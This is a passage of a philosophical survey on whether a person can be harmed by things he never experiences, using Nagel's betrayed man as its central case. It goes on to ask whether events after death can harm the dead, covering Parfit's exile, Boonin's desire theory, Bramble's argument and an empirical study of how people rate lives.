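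The comparison with the gun is harder to answer. Fischer concedes that firing a gun harms nobody if the bullet cannot hit anyone, but he thinks that what the friends say harms the man "by the very nature of the behavior". Suits complained in 2012 that Fischer had named the difference without explaining it. In 2016 Fischer tentatively suggested that people have an interest in their reputations even if they never learn of the damage, and have no comparable interest in whether someone fires a gun harmlessly. Jernberg notes that Fischer doesn't really explain what an interest is. Jernberg also thinks that reputation is almost secondary here, since the betrayal is so damaging because of its effect on the man's closest relationships.

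By this point Fischer is relying on a view about what is good for people, and a hedonist will reject it. But the gun example also creates a problem for the explanation from risk. If readers pity the betrayed man only out of habit, because betrayals are usually dangerous, the same habit should make a harmless gunshot seem to harm the people nearby. Fischer has no inclination to say that the shot harms anybody when he is sure the bullet can't hit anyone, but he still thinks the betrayal harms the man. That is only one philosopher's reaction, though probably a common one.

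Suits also concedes more than a strict hedonist can. In 2012 he counted four things as harms: suffering, the risk of suffering, being denied better experiences, and the risk of being denied them. If a risk is itself a harm, then the man in Nagel's original story is worse off than a man with loyal friends, even though he never feels any difference. A hedonist who wants to keep the experience requirement has to say that a danger that passes without any effect did no harm.

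### Why the discovery hurts

Hedonists must answer Nagel's argument from discovery separately, because it begins with a man who does suffer. They can easily explain why the news hurts. Crisp does not discuss Nagel's case, but two of his suggestions about why people value things other than pleasure apply to it. One relies on the paradox of hedonism, which is that people who aim only at pleasure tend to get less of it. A man who values his friends only for the pleasant evenings will probably enjoy those evenings less than one who cares about his friends and wants them to care about him. A hedonist can therefore advise people to treat loyalty as if it mattered in itself.

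Crisp's other suggestion is that evolution may explain why accomplishment now seems valuable in itself. He supposes that hunter-gatherers rewarded their most accomplished companions with status, esteem and a larger share of goods. A similar story could explain why people hate to lose their friends' regard, even when nothing else depends on it. Crisp accepts that there is an evolutionary story about pleasure too, but he replies that the value of pleasure seems to depend less on other people's views, and that all human beings have sought it, whereas some cultures have cared little for individual achievement. This contrast does not help much with betrayal, because it is hard to think of a society whose members don't mind when their friends turn on them.

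Neither suggestion shows that the man's distress is more *reasonable* than a phobia of moths. If loyalty matters only because it usually leads to pleasure, a man who grieves over a betrayal that didn't reduce his pleasure is rather like a hiker who keeps trembling after he sees that the snake on the path is a stick.

A better hedonist answer is that the discovery changes the man's prospects. He has lost his friends and will find it harder to trust new ones, so he has years of loneliness to be unhappy about. To test this answer, suppose he learns the truth from an old letter on the last afternoon of his life, when his friends are all dead. He has no future friendships to lose, but most people would still think his distress reasonable.

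A hedonist can say that only resentment remains, and that it is reasonable to resent a wrong even if it did no harm. You could reasonably resent the friend who left you waiting for your lift to the airport. This reply relies on the gap in the second step of Nagel's argument. But the man may also grieve for the friendships he thought he had. The man whose friends merely felt sorry for him would feel the same grief, with much less to resent. The hedonist has to say that both men are grieving over something whose absence did them no harm.

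Hedonists also cannot easily dismiss this type of argument, because some of them use it. Bramble rejects theories on which a feeling is pleasant because the person wants it. He says that, intuitively, people want the feeling because it is pleasant, so those theories seem to get the explanation backwards. Nagel makes the same complaint about the hedonist.

### The man and his life

In *The Limits of Well-Being* (1992), Kagan suggests that anything that is ultimately a benefit to a person must involve that person's intrinsic properties, meaning what he is like apart from his relations to other people and things. Having a headache is intrinsic to a man, but having an admirer in another city is not. If the same holds for harms, the friends' secret contempt cannot harm the man, because it changes only them.

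Kagan finds this premise "overwhelmingly plausible" but admits that he has no argument for it. It is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with Nagel that some goods and evils are irreducibly relational, since it denies that. It is also weaker than the experience requirement, because it allows that a painless tumour could harm a man who never feels any effect of it, since the tumour changes what he is like in himself.

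In *Me and My Life* (1994) Kagan proposes that the betrayal may make the man's life go worse without making *him* any worse off, because a man's life includes a good deal that is not part of the man, such as how his friends regard him. Sušnik applies this proposal to Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. In a variation by the philosopher Richard Taylor, the gods also give Sisyphus a desire to roll stones, so that he finds the work gratifying. One could then say that Sisyphus is doing well although his life is not. Sušnik uses the distinction to defend Epicurus, because whether death is bad for the person who died is a different question from whether it makes that person's life worse.

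Kagan's proposal accommodates ordinary opinion better than the other replies do, because people who pity the betrayed man could be right about his life while people who think he is fine are right about him. But it leaves open whether well-being is a matter of how the man is doing or how his life is going. If he has reason to care, for his own sake, how his life goes, then Nagel is right in substance and only the terms differ. If he has no such reason, a worse life is no misfortune for him. Someone who had just learned of the betrayal would take little comfort in hearing that it had damaged only his life.

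### Sentience

Willem van der Deijl offered a different argument for experientialism in 2020. Things can go well or badly for people and dogs, but apparently not for rocks. Only beings that can have experiences seem to have any well-being, which is what we would expect if well-being depended only on experience. Anyone who thinks it also depends on other things has to explain why those things never make a rock better or worse off.

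Lin answers that the right kind of theory can explain why only sentient beings have well-being without adopting the experience requirement. Suppose that well-being consists in the fulfilment of desires, and that only sentient beings can have the relevant kind of desires. Then nothing is good or bad for a rock, but a man's desire for loyal friends can still fail without his noticing. Only a married woman can become a widow, but she becomes one when her husband dies, even if the news hasn't reached her. In the same way, a being might need experiences to have any well-being at all, but its well-being could change without a change in its experiences.

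### Experiences better than pleasure

Richard Kraut is an experientialist but not a hedonist. He argues in *The Quality of Life* (2018) that well-being consists entirely in the quality of a person's experience, but he treats pleasure as one of the lower goods. He gives more weight to the experience of developing and using one's natural human powers. On a view like this, the experience of friendship can be worth much more than the pleasure it brings. But the betrayed man has that experience in full, so he is still no worse off.

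Kraut also responds to Nagel's example of an adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. He agrees that the man is much worse off than he was and than he might have been. But he thinks the man's present level of well-being is the same as an infant's, because their experiences are the same. McMahan disagrees, because he thinks the man's condition can be bad for him even while he enjoys it, since it is degrading for someone who was once a rational person. Like a hedonist, Kraut can still call the injury a misfortune because it deprived the man of experiences he would otherwise have had, whereas the hidden betrayal did not deprive the betrayed man of any.

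McMahan's other objection to Kraut bears more directly on friendship. He accepts that eating good food, listening to music and playing chess might be just as good, or almost as good, in an experience machine. But he cannot accept that loving people who do not exist, under the illusion that they love you back, could contribute to your well-being as real love does. Nagel's man differs in that his friends exist and he may be truly fond of them, but their affection for him is still an illusion. McMahan concedes that caring deeply about such things does not prove that they matter to well-being. He can think of nothing that would change the mind of someone who has reflected carefully and still finds the illusion just as good.

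An experientialist troubled by this could retreat to the weaker claim that unexperienced things can make a life better or worse, but that enough good experience always outweighs them. The betrayed man could then be better off than a miserable man with loyal friends, and few people would dispute that. But the weaker claim gives up the experience requirement, because if two lives contain exactly the same experiences, even a small unexperienced harm in one makes it worse than the other. The experientialist would then agree with Nagel that the betrayal was a misfortune for the man, and could disagree only about how large it was.

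## Whether the dead can be harmed in the same way

In the passage about the betrayed man, Nagel also mentions a dead man whose executor ignores his will, and a famous writer whose brother, people come to believe after the writer's death, wrote all his books. Nagel thinks that the dead can suffer injuries, and later in the essay he says that breaking a deathbed promise injures the man who died. He adds that, for certain purposes, one can regard time as "just another type of distance".

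Feinberg's libel, which spreads among strangers in a remote part of the country, helps to explain this remark. Even people who think the libel is harmless don't think so because Feinberg was somewhere else. Nagel suggests treating the false story about the writer the same way, since it is still about him even though it starts after his death rather than far from his home. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2026) quotes a similar thought from Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1797 that someone who repeats an evil falsehood about him a hundred years later "injures me right now". The obvious reply is that the writer, unlike Feinberg, no longer exists when the falsehood about him spreads and people start to credit his brother.

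The deathbed promise is weaker evidence than it looks. Heathwood points out that people may have other reasons to respect the wishes of the dead. Ignoring those wishes might break a promise, violate a right or misuse someone's property without making that person's life worse. The philosopher Ernest Partridge accepts that people can wrong the dead but denies that they can harm them. A hedonist can likewise say that the false friends wronged Nagel's man without harming him.

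### Dying, and what happens afterwards

Whether death harms the person who dies is a different question from whether events after death can harm them. A hedonist can accept that death harms a woman by cutting off her future pleasures. But if her executor then gives her house to the wrong niece, she loses no further pleasure, so the hedonist must say this does not harm her.

Heathwood mentions an unusual form of hedonism, described by Fred Feldman, that allows an exception. On this theory, only pleasures are good for people, but a pleasure's value depends partly on whether the thing enjoyed is real. The executor could then reduce the value of the pleasure the woman took in thinking that her favourite niece would have the house. But this theory gives up the experience requirement, since the pleasure felt the same whether or not the niece would get the house.

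Hofweber (2026), in *Ignorance and the Harm of Death*, treats both kinds of harm as possible. He thinks followers of Epicurus are too "internalistic" because they insist that a person must experience something to be harmed by it. An externalist, in his terms, can accept that suffering requires experience and still hold that distant events harm people who never experience them, even events that occur when those people are not alive. Hofweber finds this view plausible but concedes that it is not completely clear whether it is correct.

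His own proposal is that a principal harm of death is never learning the answers to questions one cares deeply about. He finds it "completely wrongheaded" to reduce the harm of death to missed pizzas and other pleasures. To show how much ignorance can matter, he describes the parents of a missing child, who may feel some relief when they learn what happened, even if the child is dead. He also allows that it may be better not to know what one's friends say behind one's back. So the betrayal could harm Nagel's man even if he is lucky not to know.

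### Parfit's exile

The best-known argument that later events can harm the dead comes from Parfit, who imagines himself as an exile. Before leaving, he tried to give his children a good education, good habits and psychological strength. He will never learn what becomes of them. In fact one child's education has made him unemployable, another has a mental breakdown and another becomes a petty thief, partly because of mistakes that Parfit made as a parent. Parfit then supposes that all this happens after his death instead. With its assumptions written out, his argument runs:

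1. The exile strongly wanted to be a successful parent.
2. His children's lives go badly, partly through his mistakes, and this makes his own life worse even though he never learns of it.
3. In the second case, his children's lives go badly in the same way and for the same reason, but he is already dead.
4. The only difference his death makes is to ensure that he will never know.
5. The exile's case shows that never knowing does not prevent the failure from being bad for him.
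6. So the failure is also bad for him in the second case.

The argument is for people who already accept the second step, as Parfit's Success Theory requires. If asked whether he wanted to have been a successful parent even after his death, the exile would say yes, so the timing of the failure makes no difference to his desire.

Parfit has chosen a favourable example, because the children's troubles show that something the exile did during his life went wrong. If an avalanche kills one of the children, Parfit thinks a Success Theorist should not count this as bad for the exile, since his desire that his children live well is not about his own life. Nagel's case is harder than the exile's, because the man who made the will did nothing badly and the only failure is the executor's.

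### Who suffers the harm, and when

The fourth step seems to leave out the fact that death ends the parent's existence as well as keeping him ignorant. The exile is alive in another country while his son is stealing, and Nagel's man is alive while his friends mock him. But when the dead man's son steals, there seems to be nobody for the theft to be bad for.

McMahan calls the principle behind this objection the Existence Requirement. As Heathwood states it, an event can be intrinsically bad for someone at a time only if that person exists at that time. Because the principle covers only intrinsic badness, an event can still harm someone who does not yet exist, through its later effects. For example, if a company dumps toxic waste near a house where a boy is born two years later, the waste can harm him by making him ill. But the theft cannot have any later effect on a dead father.

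Someone who believes in posthumous harm therefore has to say when it occurs. If it occurs after death, it has no victim, and if it occurs before death, later events seem to alter the past.

In the 1970s Feinberg looked for a victim that still exists after death, and suggested that the true subjects of harm are a person's interests, which can outlast the person. He withdrew this in 1984 because it suggested that each interest was "a little person in its own right". He then adopted George Pitcher's answer, published that year in *The Misfortunes of the Dead*, that the victim is the person who was once alive. The son's theft is bad for the father who was trying to bring him up well. According to Scarre's *The vulnerability of the dead* (2013), Feinberg thinks that the harm begins when the person acquires the interest that later events will thwart.

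This does not require a later event to cause an earlier one. Heathwood imagines a woman called Mia who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. If she smokes another in five years, that will not change today's cigarette, which was never her last, even though nobody knew it yet. In the same way, if a man wants to be cremated but his family is going to bury him, his wish is already one that will fail.

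James Stacey Taylor, a sceptic about posthumous harm, accepts that later events can make earlier statements true or false in this way. But he thinks defenders still have to show that later events can also make someone *harmed* in this way. Heathwood replies that they need only add the principle that anyone with a desire that is going to fail is worse off because of it. If so, the man's case is no more mysterious than Mia's. This seems right, but a hedonist rejects the added principle.

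Scarre reports another objection, from Walter Glannon, who holds that harm is a real change for the worse in a person's body or mind. The living father undergoes no such change when his son steals years later. But neither does Nagel's man when his friends mock him, so anyone who thinks the betrayal harmed him cannot use this objection against posthumous harm.

Pitcher's answer works best for harms that depend on desire, because the victim had the desire at a definite time. Suppose instead that ridicule is bad for people whether or not they mind it, and that mourners ridicule a dead man who never cared what anyone thought of him. If he were alive, it would be natural to say that the ridicule harmed him while it was going on. But he is dead, and there is no obvious earlier time at which to place the harm. Nagel can say that the misfortune has no date. Heathwood finds it implausible that all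 harms lack dates, since headaches are plainly bad for people while they last, and suspects that an exception for posthumous harms alone would be ad hoc.

### Boonin, Taylor and wishes that do not last

In *Dead Wrong* (2019), David Boonin argues that people can wrongfully harm the dead. A notice from the University of Colorado Boulder, *David Boonin's Book "Dead Wrong"* (2019), sets out his three central claims:

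1. An act can wrongfully harm a living person even if it has no effect on that person's conscious experiences.
2. If so, frustrating a person's desires is one way to harm that person wrongfully.
3. If so, an act can wrongfully harm a person even if it takes place after the person's death.

Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, describes Boonin's example of Alice, who wants her husband, Ted, to scatter her ashes at the top of her favourite mountain, but he flushes them down the toilet. Boonin's principle is that an act harms a person if it makes false something the person wants to be true. Boonin does not need to claim that this is the only kind of harm, or that every desire counts.

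Boonin's principle faces a difficulty when people change their minds. Chris has wanted for years to listen to rock music on his fiftieth birthday, but a week beforehand his tastes change, and on the day he wants easy listening. If his friends play easy listening, the principle seems to imply that they harm him. Boonin replies that people want many things only on the condition that they still want them when the time comes, and Chris may have wanted rock music in this way. Alice's desire was not conditional in this way, since she knew that she would not want anything by then. If Chris wanted rock music even if his tastes changed, Boonin accepts that his friends make his life as a whole go slightly worse, while making the rest of it go better.

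Asker thinks this answers only some critics, because others find it implausible that Chris suffers any harm at all. He prefers to ignore desires that people abandon but count those they lose involuntarily. Alice's desire about the mountain would then still count, because she lost it by dying rather than by changing her mind. But Heathwood describes a boy who wants to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster and loses the desire when he hits his head. He also lost his desire involuntarily, yet it seems his family can ignore it.

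A simpler solution is to count a desire only if the person still has it when the time comes to fulfil it. Chris and the boy then lose nothing, but neither does Alice. On this view, the false friends still harm Nagel's man, because he wants their loyalty on the evenings when they mock him. A desire theorist who accepts this solution can say that the failure was bad for the exile but not for the dead parent. That gives a reason to reject Parfit's fourth step that does not depend on whether either man finds out.

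Taylor rejects posthumous harm. In *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012), he defends what he calls "full-blooded Epicureanism" and applies it to suicide, euthanasia and organ procurement. *Death does not harm the one who dies* quotes his premise that an event harms a person "only if it adversely affects her experiences". On this premise, events after a woman's death cannot harm her, because they cannot affect her experiences. Taylor also denies that death itself harms the one who dies, which a hedonist need not do. His premise is incompatible with Boonin's first claim, so the two disagree mainly about living people like Nagel's man.

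### The argument in reverse

Someone who is sure that nothing can harm the dead can turn the argument around. Bramble uses it to defend the experience requirement:

1. If something could benefit or harm someone without affecting her experiences, it could do so even after her death.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm anyone after death.
3. So nothing can benefit or harm someone without affecting her experiences.

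In support of the first premise, Bramble asks why it should matter whether someone is still alive if harms need not affect experience. One answer is that the dead are no longer there to be harmed. Bramble replies that in one sense there is still a subject, the person who once existed, which is also Pitcher's view. If such a subject is not enough for harm, defenders of unexperienced harm have to explain why. The experience requirement provides an explanation, since death ends experience.

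Lin replies that a different principle would exclude posthumous harm just as well:

1. An event can be good or bad for a person in itself only if it occurs while that person exists.
2. Events after a person's death occur when that person no longer exists.
3. So events after a person's death cannot be good or bad for that person in themselves.

Nagel's man exists when his friends betray him, so this principle leaves open whether they harm him. If the principle is true, Bramble's second premise can be true even if his first is false.

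Bramble can still ask why existence should matter, and the answer may depend on the kind of harm. Lin points out that a person's friendships cannot survive without him, because he is an essential part of them. If false friendship is bad for a man, it can be bad for him only while he is alive. A desire theorist can say that the dead no longer want anything. It is harder to explain why a libel that harmed its victim in life, if it did, should stop harming him when he dies, since strangers can believe it just as easily afterwards.

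The wording of such a principle also matters. Mark Overvold, a desire theorist whom Heathwood discusses, counted a desire only if the desired event could not occur at a time when the person did not exist. This excludes everything after death, but it also excludes a man's desire not to be mocked, even while he is alive, because people can mock him after he dies too. Lin's principle avoids this problem because it depends on when the mockery actually happens.

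### Fame after death

Bramble supports his second premise with the lives of Vincent van Gogh, Emily Dickinson and other artists who were lonely, ill and unappreciated. They became enormously famous after they died, as they had dearly wished. Bramble thinks their lives were still very unfortunate, which they would not have been if posthumous events could benefit people. He admits that such benefits might exist but always be slight, though he cannot think of a principled reason why they would be.

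Scarre has a similar reaction to an imaginary painter called Vin Gough, who dies in a garret believing that he has failed. But Priam, the king of Troy, still seems tragic to him in a version of the story where Priam dies while the Greek fleet is at sea, and so never sees the Greeks destroy his city and kill his children. Scarre suggests that misery stands out in the painter's life, while the collapse of what he built stands out in Priam's. The reactions would change if the men had cared about other things. A Priam who wanted only to enjoy himself until he died would lose nothing when Troy fell, and a confident painter who worked for posterity would get what he wanted.

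These artists were so wretched that it is hard to see whether fame added anything. Comparing two versions of the same life, as with the betrayed man, would be better. Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, quotes an example from Martha Nussbaum that allows this comparison. If someone had burned the *Aeneid* when Virgil died, his life's work would have lost most of its importance, and Nussbaum finds it plausible that this would have changed the significance of his life. Yet Virgil reportedly asked for the poem to be destroyed. Saving it may have been good for him on a theory that counts achievement, but it was bad for him on a simple desire theory.

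It seems to Heathwood that most people deny that posthumous events can benefit or harm anyone. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, found that such events still change how people rate a life. They asked 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania to read 18 short life stories and rate each on scales from 0 to 100. Two of the lives appeared in two versions, one of which continued the story after the person's death. Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease, and in the longer version people learn after his death that it causes serious birth defects and has done more harm than good. Jose, a political activist, dies in prison after forty years there, and in the longer version he becomes a national hero after his death.

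| Average rating | Story ends at death | Story continues after death |
|---|---|---|
| **Alex:** goodness of life | 86.0 | 57.9 |
| **Alex:** happiness | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| **Alex:** unhappiness | 18.4 | 31.6 |
| **Jose:** goodness of life | 24.6 | 46.1 |
| **Jose:** happiness | 30.0 | 38.8 |
| **Jose:** unhappiness | 71.1 | 64.8 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The effect was much the same for religious students as for others, and it was not explained by how engaging a separate group rated the stories. Students rated Jose's life more than 20 points higher when he became famous after his death, but still well below the 68.1 they gave an ordinary life with a family and a fly-fishing hobby. This is some evidence against Bramble's second premise, though it fits his view that such lives remain unfortunate overall.

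The happiness ratings are a reason for caution, since becoming a hero after his death cannot have made Jose any happier in prison. Rozin and Stellar suggest that students' opinion of the whole story may have influenced these answers, or that they could not set aside information Jose never had. Either effect could also have distorted their ratings of how good the lives were. The students may also have been rating how admirable or useful a life was instead of the person's well-being. Alex's drug may already have been causing birth defects while he was alive, even though this was discovered only later. Nagel's writer would make a cleaner test, because he really did write the books and only people's beliefs about him change after his death.
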